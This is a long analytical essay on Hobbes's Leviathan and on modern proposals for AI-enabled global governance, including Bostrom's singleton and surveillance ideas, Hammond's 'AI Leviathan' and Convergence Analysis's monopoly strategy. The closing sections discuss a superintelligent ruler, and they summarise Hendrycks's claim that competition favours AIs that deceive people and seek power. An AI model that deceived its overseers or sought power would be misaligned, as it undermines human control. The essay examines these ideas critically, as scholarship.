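# Hobbes's Leviathan as a model for AI-enabled global governance

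## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I in the English Civil War. Its central claim is that people can live in peace only under a power strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their agreements. Hobbes named that power, the state, after a sea monster in the Bible. Writers on AI strategy have since applied the argument to the whole world, replacing Hobbes's individuals with rival states or AI developers, and his state with either a world authority equipped with AI or an AI system itself. Examples include Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and later proposals for an "AI Leviathan". Hobbes wrote about single countries and did not propose a world sovereign. He thought the constant hostility between kingdoms was less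 miserable than anarchy inside one.

### The monster and the artificial man

Columbia University's teaching sheet *Thomas Hobbes, Leviathan* explains that the word "leviathan" comes from the Hebrew Bible. The engraved title page of Hobbes's book shows a crowned giant whose body consists of many small people, with a Latin line from the Book of Job meaning that no power on earth compares with him. Hobbes explains the name only at the end of chapter 28, *Of Punishments, and Rewards*. He writes that pride and other passions have forced people to submit to government, and that in Job 41 God calls Leviathan king of the proud. He immediately adds that Leviathan is mortal and subject to decay, like every other earthly creature.

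The book's *Introduction* describes the commonwealth as a machine. Hobbes reasons that if a watch that moves itself by springs and wheels has a kind of artificial life, then people can also build an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, to protect them. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death. People are both its material and its makers. The sovereign, who holds its power and speaks for it, is always one man or one assembly.

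### Life without a common power

Hobbes argues for a sovereign by asking how people would live with no power above them to enforce agreements. Later writers usually call this condition the state of nature. Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, begins with the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so no one is strong enough to be safe. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they have roughly equal hope of getting what they want, and when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies.

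Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation, over trifles such as a word or a smile. Later uses of the argument rely mainly on distrust. If a neighbour may attack, the reasonable precaution is to master him first. Some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would happily stay within modest bounds must also expand their power, because they cannot survive for long by defence alone. A mostly peaceable population can therefore still end up at war.

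Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people are disposed to fight, even if no fighting takes place. He compares it to bad weather, which means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. While the disposition to fight lasts, nobody can count on keeping what their labour produces, so there is no farming, trade, building or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reminds readers who doubt this that they lock their doors at night and their chests even at home, although their country has laws and armed officers. He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived this way. His examples were parts of America, as he imagined them, and countries that had fallen into civil war.

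In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that people can't secure peace just by promising to leave one another alone. Reason tells everyone to seek peace, and to give up the right to take whatever they can, provided that others give it up too. But whoever keeps his side first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". Without a common power, any reasonable suspicion voids such an agreement. Pride in keeping one's word could in principle hold people to it, but Hobbes thinks such pride is too rare to rely on and that fear is the passion to count on.

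### A worked example

The problem can be stated precisely as a game in which two rivals each choose whether to hold back or to race, say by arming or by rushing out a dangerous technology. The table gives one rival's payoffs, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Hobbes. The last row adds a sovereign who detects racing with probability *p* and fines the racer *F*, so a racer loses *pF* on average.

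| One rival's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no sovereign | 5 | 1 |
| Race, with a sovereign | 5 − *pF* | 1 − *pF* |

Without a sovereign, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, racing yields 5 instead of 3, and if the other side races, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so each side still has the same reason to race.

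With a sovereign, holding back beats racing against a restrained rival when 5 − *pF* is less than 3, so *pF* must exceed 2. Against a racing rival, *pF* need only exceed 1. When *pF* is above 2, then, each does better to hold back whatever the other does. A fine of 4 requires the sovereign to catch racers more than half the time. A fine of 40 requires catching them just over one time in twenty, while a fine of 2 fails even with perfect detection. Hobbes makes the point about the size of the fine in chapter 28, where he says that a penalty smaller than the gain from a crime is the price of the crime, not a punishment. The odds of detection are added to his argument here, and they bring in surveillance.

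The game so far models competition, since each rival wants to win. Distrust can also lead rivals to race, even when neither wants to win. Suppose a lone racer gets only 2, so that both rivals like mutual restraint best. If one of them thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, he expects 3*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so he will race whenever *q* is below one half. A sovereign can prevent this with a smaller expected penalty than before, because any *pF* above 1 now makes restraint the better choice whatever the value of *q*.

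Penalties don't deter some people, such as a fanatic who expects to die committing the crime. Someone has to stop such a person before the act, which is much more intrusive than punishing crimes afterward. Hobbes gives the sovereign this right in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, where he allows the sovereign to do whatever he thinks necessary "beforehand" to prevent discord.

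### The covenant and what it leaves out

The game also assumes a sovereign who wants to enforce restraint. Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, explains how people create one. Hobbes argues that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people must place all their strength in one man or one assembly. Each person agrees with every other to give up his right of governing himself to this man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. Each thereby becomes the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace and safety.

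Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects. Chapter 18 gives two main reasons for this. Before the covenant the people are only a crowd, so a ruler could not contract with them as a single party. And if he did make a contract and some subjects later accused him of breaking it, there would be no judge above both sides, and the dispute would again be settled by force. It follows that no misconduct by the sovereign releases his subjects from the covenant. Hobbes also gives him control of the army, the courts, taxation, appointments and the censorship of books, and insists that these powers are indivisible. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared them.

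If agreements without a sword are only words, it is unclear what holds people to the agreement that creates the sword. Part of an answer is that the covenant creates the enforcer in the same act, so nobody has to perform long before the others. But that works only if enough people obey at the start. Sovereignty by conquest avoids this problem because the conqueror can already enforce obedience. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a conqueror spares the defeated and they promise obedience in return. Hobbes treats this as a real covenant and gives the conqueror exactly the same rights as a chosen ruler. People submit out of fear in both cases, whether of one another or of the conqueror. Anyone who applies the argument to global governance therefore also accepts that a sovereign's rights don't depend on how it gained power.

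Subjects keep the right to defend themselves, because they submitted in order to stay alive and so cannot have given it up. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes concludes that a man may refuse an order to kill or wound himself, or to go without food or medicine, and need not confess to a crime without assurance of pardon. In many cases he may also decline to fight as a soldier if he sends a capable substitute. These protections are limited. The sovereign may still put an innocent subject to death without wronging him, though doing so is a sin against God, and nobody may resist the state in defence of another person.

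The second, more important limit is that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only as long as he can protect them. When he no longer can, they may look for protection elsewhere, including from the enemy who defeated him.

### Foxes and lions

John Locke thought this was a mistake. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he mocked the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes and then think it safe "to be devoured by lions". Locke was attacking absolute monarchy in general, but his objection fits Hobbes closely, because Hobbes would have people escape many enemies of about their own strength by submitting to one ruler who could turn an army against them.

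At the end of chapter 18, Hobbes admits that subjects may suffer from the lusts and passions of whoever holds unlimited power, but he replies that the worst any government can do to a people in general is barely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He adds that a ruler has little reason to ruin his people, since their vigour is his own strength. In chapter 20 he argues that whoever wants to limit the sovereign must set up a greater power to do so, and that this greater power is then the real sovereign.

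Hobbes's logical point is weaker than it looks, because states can divide power among bodies that check one another, and many have done so for long periods without collapsing. His claim that the harms of government are barely noticeable beside those of civil war depends on the government, and it is false of a regime that kills millions of its own subjects. The claim about the ruler's interest holds only while he needs people to work and fight for him, so a sovereign whose machines did both would lose that reason for restraint.

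### Why Hobbes stops at the border

Hobbes writes in chapter 13 that kings stand toward one another in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed, forts on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring kingdoms. By his own definition this is war. He repeats the point in chapter 21, where independent commonwealths live in perpetual war with their cannons planted against their neighbours. Yet he does not call for a sovereign over these sovereigns. He gives his reason in one sentence, saying that sovereigns uphold their subjects' industry by this posture, so it does not lead to the misery of individuals living without a government. Farming, trade and learning continue despite the hostility between states.

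That claim is about consequences, which can change, and *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) uses this possibility to make two arguments. The first treats states as similar enough to individuals for Hobbes's original argument to apply. The political theorist Charles Beitz had objected that states are less equal than people and less exposed to sudden death. The paper responds that nuclear weapons now make whole states vulnerable to sudden destruction. The second argument does not need the analogy. For Hobbes, only individuals matter in the end, and a state's value lies in the peace it brings them. If a single world government would bring more peace, nothing in his theory favours keeping separate states. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull, whom the paper quotes, likewise found in Hobbes no good reason to resist a world government that came about by conquest.

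The second route seems sounder, and it follows from Hobbes's premises. On the first route, *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* brings the two kinds of anarchy closer together by arguing that Hobbes exaggerated the misery of the state of nature, in which families, alliances and some industry would survive. If that is right, people have less reason to accept an absolute ruler in order to escape it. The paper also concedes that states are unlikely to agree to a world government soon, and that conquest in a world full of nuclear weapons would probably increase the danger it was meant to end.

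In "Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace", the first supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant grants that a world of separate states is already a condition of war, but still prefers it to their merger under one power that has overrun the rest. He argues that laws lose force as the territory under them grows, so a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism" and then collapses into anarchy. He proposed instead a federation of republics with no power to coerce its members. Hobbes would have called its treaties mere words because no power could enforce them, and some of Kant's modern critics make much the same objection.

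Kant's prediction of collapse rests on the practical claim that a government's control weakens with distance. In the game, this means that *p* falls as the territory grows. A world government that could watch everyone equally well would avoid the anarchy he predicted but not the despotism. Hobbes expected sovereigns to fall through foreign war or internal discord, and a world government would face only the second because there would be no other states to fight.

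## Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government would be one kind of singleton, but not if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because it would then have rivals.

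The definition leaves open who decides and how. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Such a machine might be almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people ran everything else. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if it coordinates the whole of society. Once enough people followed a code that required its followers to favour one another, and could detect and punish violations, outsiders would gain by joining and the code might spread to everyone. This singleton would have no ruler, so the idea is broader than Hobbes's sovereign. It is also more demanding than his mortal Leviathan, since an agency that rebels could overthrow would not meet Bostrom's definition.

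All singletons can solve global coordination problems like the race in the earlier payoff example. Bostrom lists four that matter for the long run:

- Arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war.
- A race to colonize space that burns up the resources everyone is racing for.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.
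- Evolutionary competition that favours ways of life nobody would choose.

He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also points to technologies such as better surveillance and AI, though he notes that encryption may make a singleton less likely. The historical trend is weak evidence, because the number of sovereign states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, and most international bodies cannot coerce their members.

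### The urn and the black ball

In 2005 Bostrom presented a singleton as useful. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks whether civilization could survive without something close to one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot return a ball to the urn.

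Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret. After the first cities burned, the government could confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

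The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
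- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

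Bostrom never names Hobbes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", although both men reason from the lack of a power that can enforce restraint. Hobbes wanted to end the anarchy among individuals. Bostrom thinks some of it remains, because even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and he adds that states are still in anarchy toward one another. Hobbes could tolerate both conditions because neither ruined ordinary life. If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, new technology will make at least one of them intolerable.

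### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by what would cause the devastation. The table also shows which call for preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to stop a forbidden act before it happens.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Cause of devastation | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | A hidden risk that everyone underestimates | Caution and risk assessment, which protect only partly |
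| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people who want destruction and can easily cause it | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors with an incentive to use devastating weapons | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions | Very many people who each gain by doing slight harm | Global governance to make every state regulate, and occasionally preventive policing |

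"Safe first strike" is the closest to Hobbes's war of distrust. In the later Cold War each superpower expected to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If retaliatory weapons had been easy to find and destroy, the side that struck first would have escaped relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted. Surveillance at home doesn't solve this and may worsen it, because states that control their populations well can also tax and conscript them for larger wars. Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real case. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

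Type 0 covers only disasters that people would cause by mistake even if they were fully coordinated, and a world sovereign could easily make such a mistake. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation could have ended life on Earth. But if the leaders of the Manhattan Project had known of a 1 per cent risk, they might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, and Bostrom would count that as Type 2a.

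Some Type-1 cases require both policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refuses out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Type-2b cases seldom require such intrusive surveillance. Emissions, for example, build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterward, and missing a few does little harm. Bostrom's exception is a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join.

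### Why other remedies fall short

Bostrom considers less drastic remedies first. Halting all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is more promising, but if destruction remains easier than defence, this only delays the danger. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the secret. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for a common material like glass, and no penalty deters the apocalyptic residual.

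People's motives might change instead. Making a few powerful states more peaceable would help with Type 2a, but is hard. For Type 2b, Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. Making people altruistic enough to resist gains of up to 2 per cent would help only with technologies that pay between 1 and 2 per cent.

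For Type 1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. He also finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than about 8,000 people worldwide. There are about 3.9 tenfold steps between 1 and 8,000, and halving 8,000 removes only 0.3 of a step, or about 8 per cent of the risk, which is in line with his estimate.

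### The High-tech Panopticon

How reliable the police would have to be depends on the weapon. If 8,000 people each destroyed a city and killed 150,000 people, the total would reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Police who stopped nine in ten of them would reduce the toll to 120 million, still horrific but well below the threshold. With a pathogen that lets one person kill billions, even stopping 99.99 per cent of 8,000 independent attempts would leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. To get that chance below 1 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000.

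Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can always be watched. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation requires them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

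Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. Whether that is correct depends on the measure of GDP. In 2019, monitoring about 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion. This was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring today's population of about 8.2 billion would cost $1.15 trillion, or about 1 per cent of 2025 world GDP at market rates (roughly $115 trillion).

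False alarms may be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom mentions a cruder measure for use where universal monitoring is lacking, which is to jail anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that is 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even this ratio requires a method that wrongly condemns only one innocent person in 10,000. At one in 1,000, there would be 8 million innocent prisoners.

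### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives people a "pro tanto" reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen preventive policing and global governance. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He lists some dangers of stronger policing and governance but doesn't weigh them or judge whether such powers would be desirable all things considered.

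The powers Bostrom has in mind are limited to suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns and resolving conflicts that would otherwise end in devastation. His hypothesis doesn't require these powers to come from a treaty or a world parliament. He would also accept the rise of one superpower dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency, much as Hobbes accepted a conqueror.

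Bostrom warns that if governments wait until a black ball comes into view, they could have only hours or days to act, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this would allow "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

His main answer is "structured transparency". The system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

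Requiring several parties to approve every intervention makes it hard to act quickly. If there are five parties and each independently responds in time 99 per cent of the time, all five will do so only about 95 per cent of the time. The parties could approve general rules in advance and let the system act on them, but their veto would protect people only if nobody could change the rules or the software without the parties' consent. Bostrom leaves open how likely such a design is to work in practice. He also notes that a system with good safeguards might inspire others to build one that lacks them.

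### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He objected that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance but not for new drawbacks. Some extreme but unlikely scenarios favour less governance, and Hanson thinks it is very hard to weigh them against those that favour more. He also doubted that small groups are becoming deadlier, since he had seen no data showing this. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

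Bostrom can answer that his hypothesis is about a future discovery, which past trends might not reveal. In the "easy nukes" story, data from before 1933 would have shown nothing unusual. That seems right, but it means the evidence for the hypothesis is mostly thought experiments, and the strength of his argument depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

Another objection is that later inventions may make a black ball harmless. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without universal surveillance, so faster progress in many fields might bring such defences sooner. Bostrom agrees that vulnerabilities can close this way. But an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defence has to reach almost everyone and keep working, so discovering the defence at the same time as the weapon is not enough.

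The more serious problem is what a world state would do with its powers. Bostrom calls the solution to "safe first strike" trivial under effective global governance, which would forbid destructive use of the technology. Yet many governments that could reduce pollution at home subsidize it instead, because the beneficiaries are well organized. A world state would also want to stay ahead of its subjects, so it might look for dangerous weapons itself and suppress defences against them. Defining "effective" governance to exclude such behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is then creating governance of that kind, and structured transparency is only a sketch of how to do it.

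Tyranny might also create more people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so increases the danger. His evidence comes from the novel and from scholarship on totalitarian movements, and he does not estimate the effect's size.

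Bostrom's assumptions suggest that an increase in the residual would have to be very large to matter. If each tenfold range is equally likely, doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 would raise the Type-1 risk by only about 8 per cent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about a quarter. Surveillance that stopped nine attackers in ten would cancel out that tenfold increase. The objection is therefore strongest against mediocre surveillance, which could enrage people without catching most of them. Ćirković would add to Bostrom's ideas by mapping possible technologies in advance to locate the black balls and by working against totalitarian movements, but he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

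### Proposals for advanced AI

Bostrom's recent model for governing AI is much less centralized. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Investors everywhere, including rival governments, could buy shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

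He compares this with a national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international ones like the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat. His model would be quicker to set up because it relies on existing company law, and he argues that it would spread ownership more widely than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He concedes that share ownership is very unequal, and estimates its Gini coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92 (0 is perfect equality and 1 is ownership by one person). A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

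Shareholding could also weaken the motive to race. Suppose that in the payoff example a rival state owns a fraction *s* of the American project. If the Americans race, the rival gets 5*s* instead of 0 by holding back, and 1 + *s* instead of 1 by racing, so it does better to hold back only if *s* is above 25 per cent. Bostrom suggests, as an example, a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. He accepts that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though they might reduce the projects' urgency or scale. If racing clearly carried an extreme risk for everyone, shares might be enough to persuade rivals to give them up.

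The proposal includes a device much like structured transparency. Several countries could hold cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would stop running unless enough of them regularly signalled their approval. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With a single company, the United States could refuse licences to competitors and press other countries to ban theirs, which would come closer to a singleton. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom says he does not hold the proposal with very high conviction and developed it so that people could compare it with other options.

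In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 with it, if it prevents ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. Once he allows for safety research, the best course in many of his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He leaves out the interests of future generations, and he says in an introductory note that an overall judgment about timing would have to include other factors.

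Bostrom does not retract his earlier argument in either paper, but his emphasis has changed. In 2019 he asked what could protect civilization from black balls in general, and said little about how to achieve that protection. Now he looks for arrangements that existing companies and governments might accept before advanced AI arrives, and he gives more weight to keeping power dispersed. He would welcome international safety rules but doubts that a new world body could form quickly enough to run the leading project. He also hopes that superintelligent advisers will help people reform their institutions afterward. His 2019 reason for stronger global governance still stands, but his recent proposals do not depend on it.

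## Proposals for an AI Leviathan

Several writers have gone further than Bostrom and used Hobbes's Leviathan, or his social contract, to describe rule by AI or with its help. Depending on the writer, the ruler is a superintelligent machine, a democratic government that uses AI well, an agency that stops anyone else from building advanced AI, or a group of AIs that restrain one another.

### A superintelligent ruler

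Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that states are losing the ability to provide the protection they owe citizens under Hobbes's social contract. New technologies are giving individuals and small groups destructive power that only states used to have. Some scholars respond that states should become a little "less liberal" and adopt mass surveillance, but Torres objects that the same technologies are weakening states' ability to enforce the law at all. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" in which a friendly superintelligence governs everyone under a "post-singularity social contract" and keeps the peace when states no longer can. Torres therefore concludes that researchers should prioritize making sure that smarter-than-human AI benefits people.

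*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a later forum essay, applies the premise to AI. As algorithms become more efficient, training a model that can help make weapons gets cheaper, so such models will eventually spread, as encryption did once computing power became cheap. But cheap computing also makes policing cheaper, as Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person for universal monitoring suggests. Torres's conclusion holds only if the cost of attack falls faster than the cost of detection and defence, which will vary by weapon. A friendly superintelligence would also have to arrive before the worst weapons.

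The timing of the contract is another difficulty. If people make it after the machine exists, they will be negotiating with something that can already compel them, like the defeated people in Hobbes's account of conquest. If they make it beforehand, the developers will decide whose terms to build in.

### The printing press and the narrow corridor

The economist Samuel Hammond uses "AI Leviathan" mainly as the name of a danger. In the first of three essays in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Everyone has a reason to get a pair whatever others do, so voluntary restraint fails. Society can abandon its expectations of privacy, put up impenetrable walls, or create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people's glasses and punish violators. Hammond thinks AI is much like the glasses, because it can already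 extract private information from Wi-Fi signals or the way a person walks.

The second Foundation for American Innovation essay interprets Hobbes's argument as one about negative externalities, the costs that one person's actions impose on others. When technology lets people do more harm to their neighbours, civil conflict or harsh enforcement tends to follow. The essay's precedent is the printing press, which helped English dissenters find one another and coordinate before the Civil War, and which the essay says eventually drove the consolidation of the modern nation state. It predicts that AI will be at least as destabilizing.

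The analogy is suggestive, but printing can't have been a sufficient cause. The Dutch Republic printed more books per person than England, with looser censorship, and had no comparable civil war. Hammond also misdates the collapse of English press controls to 1643, the year Parliament brought licensing back. They had collapsed by 1641.

Hammond sees two bad outcomes, a global singleton that restores order through mass surveillance and the collapse of states that adapt too slowly. The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes the second path, on which companies and private cities gradually take over security, courts and regulation. He prefers "a constrained AI Leviathan", which Convergence Analysis, a research group, later called a "bounded leviathan". Under it, existing democratic governments would rule their own citizens and companies, gain new powers through political reform,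 and enforce the law with AI, while society remained strong enough to limit them. He takes this idea of a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

This is closer to Locke than to Hobbes, who thought a limited sovereign was no sovereign. Hammond leaves the details to a planned fourth essay. His best historical evidence also fits poorly with his forecast of shrinking government. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. Hammond answers that constitutional rights will push the most intrusive monitoring into private hands, where those rights offer less protection.

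### A monopoly on advanced AI

In 2024, Convergence Analysis treated the AI Leviathan as a strategy, borrowing the military term "theory of victory" for a desired end state and a plausible way to reach it. The end state is existential security, in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin from AI is negligible and humanity can still choose its future. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the annual risk is constant, an expected 1,000 years before failure still means an almost 10 per cent chance of failure within a century.

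In this version, a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, would stop everyone else from developing advanced AI. It would rule over rival developers and the states behind them. The first developer to succeed might impose this arrangement, or several developers might agree to set it up.

The precedent for imposing an AI Leviathan comes from Bertrand Russell. In "The Bomb and Civilization", written shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, he observed that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and in countries willing to join it in a close military alliance. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be brief. The United States would then lead a new League of Nations and, like Hobbes's sovereign, enforce a rule from which it was exempt.

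The American monopoly lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. Russell probably overestimated what it could achieve, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. An AI developer could likewise be ahead of its rivals without having the power to stop them. A government as first mover would pose a further risk. Edge's short essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that superintelligent machines would be more dangerous if governments controlled them than if companies did, because governments make their own laws and compete through violence and deception.

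Convergence Analysis weighs the AI Leviathan against two rivals without choosing between them:

- **A moratorium.** States would agree not to develop AI beyond a certain threshold. This would keep humanity's options open, but every state would have to resist the temptation to get ahead, and the agreement would need firm control over computing power. Ten or twenty years of control over data centres might be feasible. If better algorithms eventually let a laptop run a dangerous model, a permanent moratorium would have to cover personal computers too.
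- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments would fund and reward technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that defence stayed ahead of attack. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Companies have little incentive to do this unprompted, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will favour defence.

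Convergence Analysis says an AI Leviathan is not worth having if the first advanced AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. The chance of bad goals should instead be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and the moratorium a 20 per cent chance of success. Under Convergence Analysis's rule, the Leviathan would not be worth having, although it would work 70 per cent of the time and the moratorium only 20 per cent. Even with the right comparison, the two failures are not equally bad, since states could try again after a failed moratorium, while a badly built Leviathan might make its mistakes permanent.

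### Many AIs against one

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the term "AI Leviathan" quite differently, to mean a group of cooperating AIs, supported by humans, that band together against any AI that tries to exploit or dominate the rest. The AIs rule one another, and the group gets its power from members who delegate theirs in exchange for protection and order. He proposes this because, he argues, competition will favour selfish AIs that deceive people and seek power, even if some developers build safe ones.

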